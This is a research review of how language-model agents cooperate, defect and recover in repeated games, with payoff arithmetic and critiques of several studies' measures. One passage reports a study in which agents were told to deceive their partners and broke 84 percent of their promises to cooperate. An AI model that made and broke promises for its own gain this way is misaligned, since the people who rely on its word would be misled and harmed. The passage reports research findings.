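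Researchers could test this better by first asking the agent which choice earns more in the last round. An agent that correctly answers "defect" and then cooperates has knowingly given up points. Researchers could then raise the number of points at stake to see how many the agent is willing to give up.

### Do agents stop earlier as they gain experience?

People who play several games of known length learn to defect earlier. Jung and colleagues looked for this pattern in five small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using groups of five copies of the same model. In each episode, every pair in the group played one match, and the prompt stated that it would last exactly ten rounds. Agents saw the history of their current match and anonymous records of earlier episodes, but they couldn't link a partner to its behavior in those episodes.

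The main measure was the round in which an agent first defects against a given partner, set to 11 if it never does. If agents learn backward induction as people do, this number should fall from one episode to the next.

The round of first defection works well as a measure for people because they usually cooperate for some time and then stop for good. Jung and colleagues found that their agents often didn't play this way. Some defected at random early in the match, and others switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. Suppose an agent in a ten-round match defects by chance in 10 percent of rounds and otherwise cooperates. Its first defection comes in round 6.9 on average, although its cooperation doesn't decline. An agent that cooperates for six rounds and then defects for the remaining four has nearly the same score, 7, but its cooperation has unraveled. An early first defection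 is therefore weak evidence of learned backward induction in these groups.

Jung and colleagues also tested whether a few persistent cooperators could hold a group together, as Mao and colleagues found with people. They instructed two of the five agents to cooperate by default, forgive occasional defections and avoid defecting near the end. These two were following orders, so the informative results are those of the other three, compared with agents in groups where nobody received the instruction:

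| Model | Change in cooperation rate | Change in first defection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +14.2 points | 1.3 rounds later |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | +11.8 points | 0.5 rounds later |
| Olmo-3-7B | +0.9 points | Almost none |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −11.5 points | None |
| Gemma-3-12B | −8.9 points | 2.9 rounds earlier |

The first three are reasoning models, and Jung and colleagues conclude that persistent cooperators help only reasoning models. But Olmo hardly benefited, so the conclusion depends on the other two. Llama's cooperation fell by more than 11 points while the timing of its first defection didn't change, which again shows the weakness of the first-defection measure. The fall is consistent with another of their tests, in which Llama cooperated more with exploitative scripted partners than with generous ones.

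#### What a reminder of the long run changes

Jung and colleagues read Qwen3-8B's reasoning and found that it often defected after calculating the payoff of a single round. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1, which is always more. The calculation is correct for one round but leaves out the effect of the current choice on the partner's later choices, so it gives the same answer in round 3 as in round 10. An agent that uses backward induction also defects, but only after reasoning about the later rounds.

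Jung and colleagues therefore added a sentence to the prompts for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, reminding agents that the best choice for one round may not produce the highest total. Qwen's groups cooperated more and first defected later, and the improvement lasted beyond the early rounds. In a separate test of 30-round matches against scripted partners, the gap between Qwen's cooperation rates with generous and exploitative partners grew from 53 to 80 percentage points. Llama changed little in either test.

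The fair comparison is the rise from 53 to 80 points. The paper's summary makes the effect look larger because it compares the 80 points for Qwen alone with an average of 29 for all three reasoning models.

The reminder added no new information about the game, since the prompt already gave its length and asked for the highest total score. It may have made Qwen consider later rounds, or it may have acted as a hint that the researchers wanted cooperation. Adding the same sentence to a single-round game would help distinguish between these explanations. That game has no later rounds to consider, so a rise in cooperation would suggest that the sentence acted as a hint.

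### When the agents never knew the end

All of these interpretations depend on what the agents knew about the length of the game. Researchers know how many rounds they programmed and can easily, but mistakenly, assume that the agents knew too. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found this mistake in the first version of their paper.

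Pechon-Elkins and Chun had seven models play 400 games of the prisoner's dilemma, exchanging messages before each choice. In the first version of their paper, they described a game of random length with a maximum that the players knew, and compared the models' cooperation with the prediction from backward induction. When they rechecked the records, they found that every game had lasted 15 rounds and that the prompt had shown only the number of the current round, so the agents could not have known that round 15 was the last.

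The correction matters because cooperating in round 15 contradicts selfish play only if the players know the game ends there. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore withdrew the comparison. Their experiment can't show whether these models would defect in a round they knew was the last.

The uncorrected data also showed a drop in cooperation that the agents hadn't chosen. The experiment limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. Kimi K2, a reasoning model, often reached the limit before giving a visible answer, and the program recorded each empty answer as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of its 1,920 choices. In the uncorrected data, cooperation fell to 76 percent. Among valid answers, cooperation was 94.5 percent in the first two rounds, 89.4 percent in rounds 9 and 10, and 89.5 percent in rounds 11 to 15.

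Even the corrected figures may be slightly too low for the later rounds. The other agents saw Kimi K2's empty answers as real defections, so some may have retaliated. The first version of the paper had said that Kimi K2 timed its defections strategically.

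## Why do some groups hold a middling level throughout?

A group can hold a middling level for two reasons. Its members may give a fixed default, such as half of their tokens or an equal share of a target, whatever the others do. Or they may respond to each other but have already reached a level at which their responses keep contributions steady. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recorded seven o3-mini agents giving exactly 10 tokens in every round, which either reason could explain.

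Self-play can't separate the two. The table shows what an agent in the 20-token public goods game would give next under three simple rules:

| Rule | Others just gave 10 | Others just gave 0 | Others just gave 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Copy the others' average | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Give 5 plus half of the others' average | 10 | 5 | 15 |

A group of identical agents that starts at 10 stays at 10 under every rule. The rules lead to different choices only when the others give a different amount, which never happens if all the copies start with the same amount. To tell the rules apart, an experimenter therefore has to pair the agent with partners who give more or less than its usual amount. Another test is to change the payoffs so that the usual amount becomes a bad choice.

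A group can also hold a middling average without any agent contributing a middling amount. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, each of three agents contributes either 10 or nothing. If such a group stays at two thirds of the maximum, either the same two agents always contribute or the agents take turns keeping their money.

### A game in which the equal split can be a mistake

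*Cooperation Without Adaptation* reports 3,950 games that vary the partners and the payoffs. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, then sees what the others paid. If the pool reaches 120 units by the end, players keep whatever they haven't paid. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining savings with probability p. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round, half of each player's starting amount.

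A player who pays x units in total can expect to keep

40 − x if the pool reaches the target, and

(1 − p) × (40 − x) if it doesn't.

When p = 0, both amounts are 40 − x, so the payer loses every unit paid, whatever the others do, and nobody else benefits.

When there is some risk, the group's best plan is either to contribute just enough to reach the target or to contribute nothing. Reaching the target takes an average of 20 units per player and leaves 20. Contributing nothing leaves each player with 40 × (1 − p) on average, which is more than 20 when the risk p is below one half. The group therefore does best by contributing nothing below that point and exactly 120 units above it. However, contributing nothing is an equilibrium at every risk below 100 percent, because a single player can add at most 40 units, which isn't enough to reach the target alone.

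The researchers tested one model from each of five companies, choosing the kind of model that people might use to run many agents at once. Six copies of each model played ten games at each of eleven risk levels. The table shows the average total payment per agent:

| | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Games reaching the target, all risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 or 20 | 20 | |
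| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 100% |

Four of the models paid close to an equal share at every positive risk. Their average payments at risks of 50 percent or more differed by at most 0.2 units from those at lower positive risks. Gemini was the most consistent, with 99.7 percent of its agents paying exactly 2 units in all ten rounds. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half of the games at a 90 percent risk and in none at 10 percent.

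A very cautious player could reasonably pay 20 units at a 10 percent risk, preferring a guaranteed 20 to a 90 percent chance of 40. But caution can't explain paying when there is no risk, and four of the five models did so, paying about as much as they did at other risk levels. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, paid nothing at zero risk and its usual 20 at 10 percent, so it responded to whether there was a risk but not to how large it was.

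Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna paid about the same at low and high risk, even though they could usually tell whether paying would earn more than not paying. In some games, the researchers asked one agent whether a player would end up with more on average by paying 2 every round and reaching the target, or by paying nothing and missing it. The answers had no effect on the game. Claude Haiku 4.5 was always right, Gemini was right 99 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84 percent. Yet the agents from these three models that were asked the question paid an average of 20.1 units at a 10 percent risk and 20.3 at 90 percent. Qwen and Grok were right only 33 and 46 percent of the time, because they mostly said that paying nothing would earn more, even at a 90 percent risk. The question was easier than choosing a move in the game, because it described both outcomes and an agent choosing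 a move has to work them out for itself.

### What agents do when their partners pay too little or too much

In 1,000 of the games, one agent played with five scripted partners without knowing they were scripted. The partners paid 0, 2 or 4 in every round, or roughly the average of what the other players had paid in the previous round. The agent should pay nothing if its partners always pay 0, because the group can't reach the target, or if they always pay 4, because the group reaches it without the agent's help.

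Agents played optimally in only 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all of these the best choice was to pay exactly 20 units, the equal split. But this standard for optimal play is too strict with partners who always pay 0 or 4, because an agent would have to pay nothing from the first round, before it could know anything about them. Four of the models paid 2 in the first round of every game, so they could not play optimally with these partners.

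Payments made after the outcome was certain are better evidence, because no belief about the partners can justify them. With partners who always paid 0 or 4, the outcome was nearly always certain after round 6. The table shows how many units the agent paid per game before and after that point:

| Model | Paid before: partners pay 0 / partners pay 4 | Paid after: partners pay 0 / partners pay 4 |
|---|---|---|
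| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 / 14.2 | 0.1 / 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 / 10.9 | 0.2 / 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 / 4.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 / 12.3 | 12.1 / 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 / 16.7 | 11.1 / 16.2 |

Qwen and Grok wasted between 8 and 16 units per game. Arithmetic errors may explain some of this waste, since the prompt listed every payment but not the total. But the other three models almost always stopped when they should have, so it was possible to work out the total from the prompt.

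Before that point, the models responded differently to their partners. Dividing their payments by six gives a rough rate per round. Gemini paid about 2.3 units a round when its partners paid nothing and 1.8 when they paid 4, so it mostly kept to its default until the outcome was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 1.3 and 2.4 in the same two cases, which looks like conditional cooperation. Qwen paid 3.0 when its partners paid nothing and 2.1 when they paid 4, as if to make up for the shortfall. GPT-5.6 Luna paid 1.4 and 0.8, less than its usual 2 in both cases.

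In self-play, all four of these models paid about 2 units in most rounds. Their payments hardly changed with the risk, which is what the paper means by a "default". When partners always paid the same amount, the type of partner explained between 69 and 92 percent of the variation in what these models paid, while the risk explained at most 5 percent, even including its interaction with the type of partner.

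The researchers also checked how well simple rules predict the models' choices across all games with the standard prompt. For these four models, "always pay 2" and "copy the group" each predicted 81 to 96 percent of choices correctly, and the two rules' accuracy never differed by more than 2 percentage points for the same model. Although these games included scripted partners and mixed groups, the two rules still led to the same choice in most situations.

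#### Repeating the first move

Grok's behavior fits neither explanation very well. It opened with 4 units in 103 of its 200 games with scripted partners and 2 units in the other 97, and then mostly repeated its first move. The rule "repeat your own last move" predicted 86 percent of its choices, compared with 68 percent for copying the group and 41 percent for always giving 2.

With partners who always paid 2, Grok paid an average of 29.9 units per game, or about 3 per round, although the rules don't allow a payment of 3. The average falls in the middle because in 24 of the 50 games Grok paid 2 in every round, and in another 24 it paid 4 in every round.

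### How much of the default comes from the prompt

The standard prompt stated that the group "must" reach the target and mentioned the equal split twice, but never specified what the agents should try to achieve. The researchers changed each of these features separately.

When the prompt no longer included its two mentions of the equal split, Qwen's average payment rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units and Grok's from 35.1 to 40.0, the most that an agent can pay. No model's average fell significantly. Gemini still paid 20 units, so it could evidently work out the equal split from the target. Qwen's middling level therefore depended on the prompt's wording. Without the mentions, Qwen's groups reached the target every time but earned less, because they paid far more than they needed to.

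A number in the prompt can also influence a single choice. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) tested seven models in a game where four players need to contribute 60 tokens in total, an average of 15 each. The prompt already contained a contribution of 0, 15 or 30 that the model could change. When the prompt described this number as "pre-selected", the probability of choosing it rose by 41 percentage points on average. When the prompt told the model to pick whatever number it preferred, the increase was only 15 points. The effect differed greatly between models, and Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 were hardly affected in this game. Since each model made only one choice, the study can't show whether the effect would last over several rounds.

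In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, stating a goal had the largest effect at zero risk. The researchers first replaced "must", "disaster" and similar words with neutral ones. They then added an opening that told the agent that only its own final payoff mattered. The table gives the average payments without and with this opening:

| Model | p = 0: neutral / goal stated | p = 0.1: neutral / goal stated | p = 0.9: neutral / goal stated |
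|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 / 0.3 | 20.9 / 19.8 | 21.2 / 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 / 1.4 | 20.0 / 20.2 | 20.0 / 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 / 0.2 | 19.4 / 7.7 | 19.4 / 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 / 4.8 | 18.9 / 6.4 | 18.6 / 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 / 36.7 | 39.4 / 36.7 | 40.0 / 38.7 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini nearly stopped paying at zero risk, so their default of paying an equal share is easy to override when paying is pointless. They may have treated reaching the target as their task until the prompt gave them a different one. At a 10 percent risk, though, both still paid the equal share. Only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a low payment at low risk to an equal share at high risk.

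The neutral prompt still mentioned the equal split, and the researchers didn't test the prompt without those mentions at zero risk. The phrase "an average of 2 per player per round" could therefore explain much of the pointless giving. They also tried only one wording of the goal, a selfish one. Asking agents to maximize the group's earnings would test whether any clear goal is enough to stop this giving, since paying at zero risk reduces those earnings too.

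### When a steady group fails in the last round

A group can hold its level for nine rounds and still miss its target. Qwen agents paid 2 units in 99 percent of their choices in rounds 1 to 9, but 95 percent of them paid nothing in round 10. The most common pool before the last round was 108 units, and one more payment of 2 from each agent would have brought it exactly to the target. Only 2 of 110 groups reached the target, but all 110 would have if every agent had repeated its previous payment.

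This drop differs from the endgame defection that backward induction predicts. In a public goods game, a selfish player earns more by keeping its tokens in the last round. Here, if the pool stands at 108 and the others are about to pay 2 each, an agent that also pays ends with 20 units. An agent that keeps its last 2 units has 22, but the group misses the target and the agent has a 90 percent chance of losing everything, so its expected payoff is 2.2. Across all games with the standard prompt, Qwen skipped the last payment 93 percent of the time when the group needed it, and just as often when the others could reach the target without it. It seems to have responded to the round number and not to the state of the pool. The rate also varied with the prompt, from 41 to 100 percent.

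One such agent can make an otherwise reliable group fail. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of five Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and one Qwen agent succeeded in all 30, because the Claude agents usually contributed a little more than their share. Of all the mixed groups that included Qwen, 323 failed. 298 of those would have succeeded if their Qwen agents had each contributed 2 units instead of nothing in the last round, with no other changes.

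GPT-5.6 Luna's groups sometimes failed for a more strategic reason. Its agents skipped the last payment only 2 percent of the time when the group needed it, but 53 percent of the time when equal payments by the other five would have been enough to reach the target. Since all six agents were in the same position, too many skipped. In self-play, groups with exactly 108 units in the pool after round 9 reached the target 92 percent of the time, compared with only 27 percent for groups with 110 to 118 units. These agents had been paying attention to the pool while holding a steady level, but this became obvious only when some of them had a chance to save money.

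### Steady contributions without a target

An equal split can't explain every steady level of cooperation, because many games have no target to divide. Teo had Qwen 2.5 models play the public goods game that Herrmann and colleagues had run with people. Teo varied the models' size (from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters), the randomness of their answers, their numerical precision, the wording of the prompt, and whether the developers had trained them to follow instructions. There were 360 combinations of these settings, each with 24 groups.

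Average contributions rose by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens a round, depending on the size of the model. Over ten rounds, that adds up to one or two tokens, while the St. Gallen students' contributions fell by about eight. Contributions declined in only a few combinations, all of them with the 3-billion-parameter model and a competitive prompt. The steepest of these declines was 0.63 tokens a round, compared with 0.91 for the students.

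Training a model to follow instructions raised its first contribution more than any other setting did. The gap between models with and without this training seems to have narrowed in the second half of the game, so part of the average rise may come from the models without it catching up rather than from growing cooperation among the others.

#### Teo's explanation

Teo explains these results with level-k theory, which sorts players by how many steps they take in reasoning about others. In one well-known game, players each guess a number between 0 and 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player might guess 50. A level-1 player expects others to guess 50 and guesses 33, while a level-2 player expects 33 and guesses 22. In Teo's account, a model acquires a level for each category of game during training and keeps to it for the whole game, without updating its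 expectations or reasoning backward from the end.

Behavior in the last round seems to support this. Teo told some agents that they were in the final round, but the 32-billion-parameter model still gave its usual amount at four of the five randomness settings. The instruction-tuned version of this model did respond to the general description of the game, giving between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when every round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another than when the game had a fixed length. Teo concludes that the model recognizes the type of game but doesn't reason about how far into it they are.

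Punishment also failed to raise contributions. Among people, it increased the final contribution by about 12 tokens, but the agents' final contributions fell by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens. This is weaker evidence of a static level than it may seem, because punishment gave many of these agents no reason to contribute more. At three of the six model sizes, agents who contributed more also received more punishment. The program also recorded unreadable punishment decisions as zero.

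#### Why conditional cooperation needn't lead to a decline

The answers Teo's largest model gave to hypothetical questions had a slope of 0.47 to 0.70, similar to that of people who cooperate conditionally. Those people usually contribute less over time, but the model's contributions didn't fall.

The response rule from the first section, a + b times the others' average, could explain these middling levels. A group that follows it declines only if it starts above its resting level of a / (1 − b), which can be well above zero if a is large enough.

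Teo reports the slopes but not the values of a. They can be estimated by assuming that groups had settled by the last round, when contributions should equal a / (1 − b). The table uses the final contributions of instruction-tuned models with a neutral prompt and no punishment:

| Model size | Slope b | Final contribution | Value of a needed to stay there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.12–0.23 | 13.0 | 10.0–11.4 |
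| 7 billion | 0.25–0.34 | 15.6 | 10.3–11.7 |
| 32 billion | 0.47–0.70 | 8.0 | 2.4–4.2 |

The largest model would therefore have to give between 2.4 and 4.2 tokens when the others give nothing. In Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment, people gave about 1 on average. With that value and a slope of 0.57, which Teo measured at a medium level of randomness, a group would sink to about 2 tokens. Two or three tokens of unconditional giving could thus make the difference between a stable middling level and a steep decline.

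The rule could also explain a slight rise. If b is 0.5 and a group starts 1.7 tokens below its resting level, a straight line fitted to its ten rounds rises by about 0.145 tokens a round, the average that Teo found for the largest model. Most of the increase would come in the first few rounds, which could be checked by looking at the rounds individually.

#### A static level or a response rule?

The response rule is the simpler explanation for the largest model, because it uses the slope that Teo measured. A model that always gave the same amount would have a slope of zero. Teo accepts that the model has a response rule, but argues that it doesn't update its response during play. Agents can still produce a flat trajectory without updating, by applying the same rule in every round.

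The missing last-round drop doesn't favor either explanation, since neither a fixed amount nor a rule based only on the previous round depends on how many rounds remain. The effect of an uncertain end is also compatible with both. Conditional cooperation amplifies differences in *a*, so if the difference of 1.8 to 3.3 tokens reflects where the groups settled, the value of *a* would have to be only about 0.5 to 1.7 tokens higher in the open-ended game. The category of game could determine *a*, as Teo's account suggests, while the agents still respond to each other.

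Teo's account fits the smaller models better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gives nearly the same amount whatever the others do (its slope is between 0.12 and 0.23). Even the largest model's answers to a hypothetical question may not predict what it does during a game. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which plan would earn more, but paid about the same amount at low and high risk.

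Evidence from actual play suggests that at least one model in this family responds to others. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model play six different games for 20 rounds, and controlled which agents could see each other's past choices. In every game, changes in an agent's choices were related to the earlier choices of the agents it could see, even after accounting for the general trend in the group. In the public goods game, groups earned the most when agents saw only their own history and a summary of the last round, without other agents' individual choices. Ilami and Heydari attribute this to free riding spreading among agents who can see each other.

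Editing the history in the prompt would test the two explanations. Suppose a group of the largest Qwen 2.5 agents has settled at 8 tokens, with b = 0.6 and a = 3.2. The response rule predicts that an agent will give 14 tokens if its prompt shows that the others gave 18 in the last round, and 4.4 if it shows that they gave 2. An agent with a static level would give 8 in both cases. The first choice after the edit is the most informative, because a group that follows the response rule would soon drift back toward 8 tokens and look static.

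## Why do some agents alternate between cooperation and defection?

In a public goods game, agents that respond to each other can settle on giving half their tokens. The prisoner's dilemma has no halfway option, so two agents that respond in kind may take turns defecting instead. This can happen after a single defection, even if neither agent intends to alternate.

### How one defection puts two agents out of step

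Suppose two agents both play tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. They cooperate until agent A defects once, by mistake or as an experiment. In the next round, B copies that defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In the round after that, A defects and B cooperates, and they keep alternating because each copies the other's previous move.

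Whether this leads to alternation depends on how long each agent retaliates. The table starts in the round of A's first defection, with C for cooperate and D for defect:

| Rule that both agents follow | A's moves | B's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the partner's last move | D C D C D C | C D C D C D |
| Defect if the partner defected in either of the last two rounds | D C D D D D | C D D D D D |

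Under the second rule, the two retaliations overlap and the agents defect in every round from the third on. Permanent retaliation produces the same sequence. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4, now an old model, played this way, defecting for good after one defection even if its partner cooperated later. Agents therefore alternate only if they retaliate briefly. A long visible history makes alternation less likely if it prolongs retaliation.

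Two tit-for-tat players can stop alternating only if one of them departs from the strategy. Both return to cooperating if the agent due to defect cooperates instead, and both keep defecting if the agent due to cooperate defects. Generous tit for tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection, can therefore break what *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* calls a "death spiral".

Alternating can earn agents more than mutual cooperation, though it earns less under the standard payoffs. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas that Affonso used, a lone defector gets 7 points and a lone cooperator gets 0, so agents that take turns defecting average 3.5 points a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

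### An example with measured response rates

Real agents don't copy their partners perfectly. Affonso measured how often each model cooperates right after its partner cooperated (its reciprocation rate) and right after its partner defected (its forgiveness rate). For Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 92.8 and 4.5 percent, respectively.

Suppose two agents with these rates play each other and respond only to the last move. After mutual cooperation, both cooperate again with probability 0.928 × 0.928 = 0.86. After a one-sided defection, the victim retaliates with probability 0.955 and the defector cooperates with probability 0.928, so the two switch sides with probability 0.89. Mutual defection repeats with probability 0.955 × 0.955 = 0.91. The full set of probabilities is:

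| This round | Next round: both cooperate | Next round: one cooperates | Next round: both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 86.1% | 13.4% | 0.5% |
| One cooperates | 4.2% | 88.9% | 6.9% |
| Both defect | 0.2% | 8.6% | 91.2% |

Once the agents start alternating out of step, they continue for about nine rounds on average. When they stop, they move to mutual defection more often than to mutual cooperation (6.9 versus 4.2 percent).

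The average cooperation rate follows the same kind of response rule as contributions in a public goods game:

next cooperation rate = 0.045 + 0.883 × (this round's cooperation rate).

If both agents cooperate in round 1, the expected cooperation rates for rounds 1 to 10 are 100, 93, 86, 81, 76, 71, 68, 64, 61 and 59 percent. Cooperation falls by about two fifths over the ten rounds, even though neither agent's choices depend on when the game ends. In a longer game, the rate would approach 38 percent.

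The smooth decline appears only in the average across pairs. The average falls because more and more pairs have left mutual cooperation. About 26 percent of pairs would cooperate in all ten rounds. In round 10, both agents would be cooperating in 34 percent of pairs, one of them in 49 percent, and neither in 17 percent. Plotting each run separately doesn't reveal the alternation if the plot averages the two players, because a pair that takes turns defecting has a cooperation rate of 50 percent in every round.

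The long-run level depends on the balance between forgiveness and unprovoked defection. With a forgiveness rate f and a reciprocation rate r, it is

f / (f + 1 − r).

Agents that forgive defections at the same rate as they defect unprovoked end up cooperating 50 percent of the time, no matter how low both rates are. Opus 4.6 forgives 4.5 percent of defections, and its long-run cooperation level is 38 percent. If it defected after only 1 percent of its partner's cooperative moves and forgave at the same rate as now, that level would be 82 percent.

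This example is only an illustration, because Affonso paired Opus 4.6 only with scripted partners, never with a copy of itself, and pooled the rates over ten cooperation games. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, the model always cooperated with a partner that did the same, so two copies might never make different choices in that game. The forgiveness rate is also imprecise, because it is based on about 8 cooperative choices out of 179. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 9 percent, and that uncertainty alone would put the long-run level anywhere between 24 and 54 percent.

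### Four ways of responding to a partner

Affonso uses the two rates to sort models into four types. The last column applies the formula above to two copies of each example model:

| Type | Example | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Calculated long-run level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reciprocator | Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 38% |
| Grudge-holder | Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 2% |
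| Unconditional defector | GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1% |
| Anti-reciprocator | Llama-3.3-70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 21% |

The four types don't cover every model. Affonso's supplementary material adds moderate and weak reciprocators, which account for 8 of the 25 models. It also defines grudge-holders as models that forgive less than 3 percent of defections. GPT-4.1 fits that definition because it forgives 1.5 percent, but Affonso lists it as a strict reciprocator.

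A low forgiveness rate also doesn't show that a model holds a grudge. Tit for tat and permanent retaliation both have a forgiveness rate of zero, because both defect immediately after a defection. Only permanent retaliation keeps defecting once the partner cooperates again, so a grudge should lower the reciprocation rate. The Gemini 3 models reciprocate less than the frontier Claude models, but they also defect in round 10, the last round, whatever their partner has done. Gemini 3 Pro defected about 83 times right after its partner had cooperated. If its partners cooperated about as often in round 9 as in other rounds, roughly half of those defections came in round 10. Last-round defection can therefore explain much of what looks like a grudge.

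#### Llama's reversed pattern

Affonso calls Llama-3.3-70B's reversed response exploitable because a partner could earn more by defecting. The 8-point gap between the two rates is too large to be chance, since they are based on over 3,000 choices.

But pooling different games can create such a gap even if the model ignores its partner. Suppose a model cooperates 10 percent of the time in one game, where partners cooperate 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in another, where partners cooperate 20 percent of the time. If both games have the same number of rounds, the model's pooled cooperation rate is 15 percent after its partner cooperates and 23 percent after its partner defects, almost the same as Llama's. Separate rates for each game would show whether Llama really responds to defection by cooperating more.

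If Llama tends to do the opposite of its partner's last move, the effect is too weak to produce a visible cycle. Two agents that always did this would switch together between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. With Llama's rates, any departure from the long-run average would shrink to about 8 percent of its size in the next round.

### When retaliation settles into mutual defection

In one game from *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), two language model agents stopped matching each other's moves and then got stuck. Pairs of Gemma-3-12B agents played the prisoner's dilemma for 30 rounds without knowing the number of rounds. A program flipped 10 percent of their moves, so on average about one round in five had at least one flipped move. The prompt warned that either player might occasionally make an unintended move, so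 an agent could never be sure whether a defection was deliberate.

In one game without messages, two agents cooperated until one defected in round 6. Its reasoning described the move as a "calculated risk" to test its opponent. Each agent then responded to the other's previous move, and one often went back to cooperating just as the other retaliated. By round 20, both had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected in every round until the end.

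Tirapongprasert and colleagues compare the pair to two tit-for-tat players that have fallen out of sync. The comparison fits the middle of the game but not the end, because strict tit-for-tat players never give up on a partner. The agents seem to have been harsher overall than tit-for-tat. When the researchers compared agents playing without messages to a library of known strategies, the closest matches included one that punishes each defection twice. Two players using that strategy soon defect permanently, as in the table of rules above.

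#### Why it is hard to get out

After a long series of mutual defections, a tit-for-tat partner looks the same as one that always defects. An agent can tell them apart only by cooperating and seeing how the partner responds. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube found in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) that this confusion affects how a model plays. Their 14-billion-parameter reasoning model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five scripted partners, including tit for tat. The model saw the last ten rounds and was not told which strategy its partner used.

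The researchers stopped the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it what kind of partner it was facing and what it would do. As mutual defections accumulated against tit for tat, the model became more likely to identify its partner as one that always defects and more likely to defect. It ended almost half of these rounds with the wrong answer. In 94.6 percent of those cases, it had given the right answer earlier in the same reasoning.

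An agent can try to escape mutual defection by cooperating twice in a row. If ten rounds remain and the partner always defects, the agent loses 2 points compared with continuing to defect. Against tit for tat, it loses 1 point in the first round but gains 2 in each of the next nine if both keep cooperating, for a net gain of 17. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance that the partner plays tit for tat is above about 11 percent. Occasional flipped moves would make the attempt less favorable.

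### Repairing cooperation

Messages helped the Gemma agents return to cooperation. In half of the games, each agent could send its partner one sentence after choosing its move, and the partner read it before choosing again. In one of these games, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17. One of them wrote that it was defecting but hoped they could both cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in round 18 and in most of the remaining rounds.

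These are single games, but the averages show the same pattern. Among agents with no special instructions beyond maximizing their payoff, the probability of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 0.09 without messages to 0.22 with them. The confidence intervals, 0.05 to 0.14 and 0.18 to 0.27, don't overlap.

The most important factor is whether both agents return to cooperation in the same round, because a lone cooperator meets another defection and the pair may start alternating again. If the agents decided independently, the probability of both returning in the same round would be 0.8 percent without messages and 4.8 percent with them. Messages probably raise the probability by more than this, since agents can use them to agree on a round.

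The benefit depends on agents keeping their promises. Tirapongprasert and colleagues instructed some agents to deceive their partners for their own gain, and these agents broke 84 percent of their promises to cooperate. Agents without special instructions broke 1.1 percent, and agents told to be benevolent broke none. A deceptive agent's promise is therefore almost useless for predicting its next move, and forgiving such an agent mostly leads to another defection.

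#### A planned betrayal and a concession

Agents can also repair cooperation without messages. In the number-picking game from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, two Gemini Pro agents earn the most together if each picks 3.75. After the agents settled on this number, the researchers took control of one player and raised its number to 5.625 in round 6, which maximizes a player's profit when the other picks 3.75. By the game's profit formula, the betrayal raised that player's profit by about 3.5 points and lowered the other's by about 7. The other agent retaliated by raising its number to 5.

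In round 7, the researchers lowered the first player's number to 2.5, well below the cooperative level, and the agent went back to 3.75. The concession ended the repeated retaliation. If the first player had copied the agent's 5 instead, the agent would have had a new reason to retaliate.

This single controlled sequence can't establish how often concessions work. The researchers also tested a very generous concession, so we can't tell whether simply going back to 3.75 would have been enough. For a related game, they used a cooperative prompt instructing agents to match cooperation and punish exploitation. If the agents in this test had similar instructions, they may have just been following them.

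### Do any agents alternate regularly?

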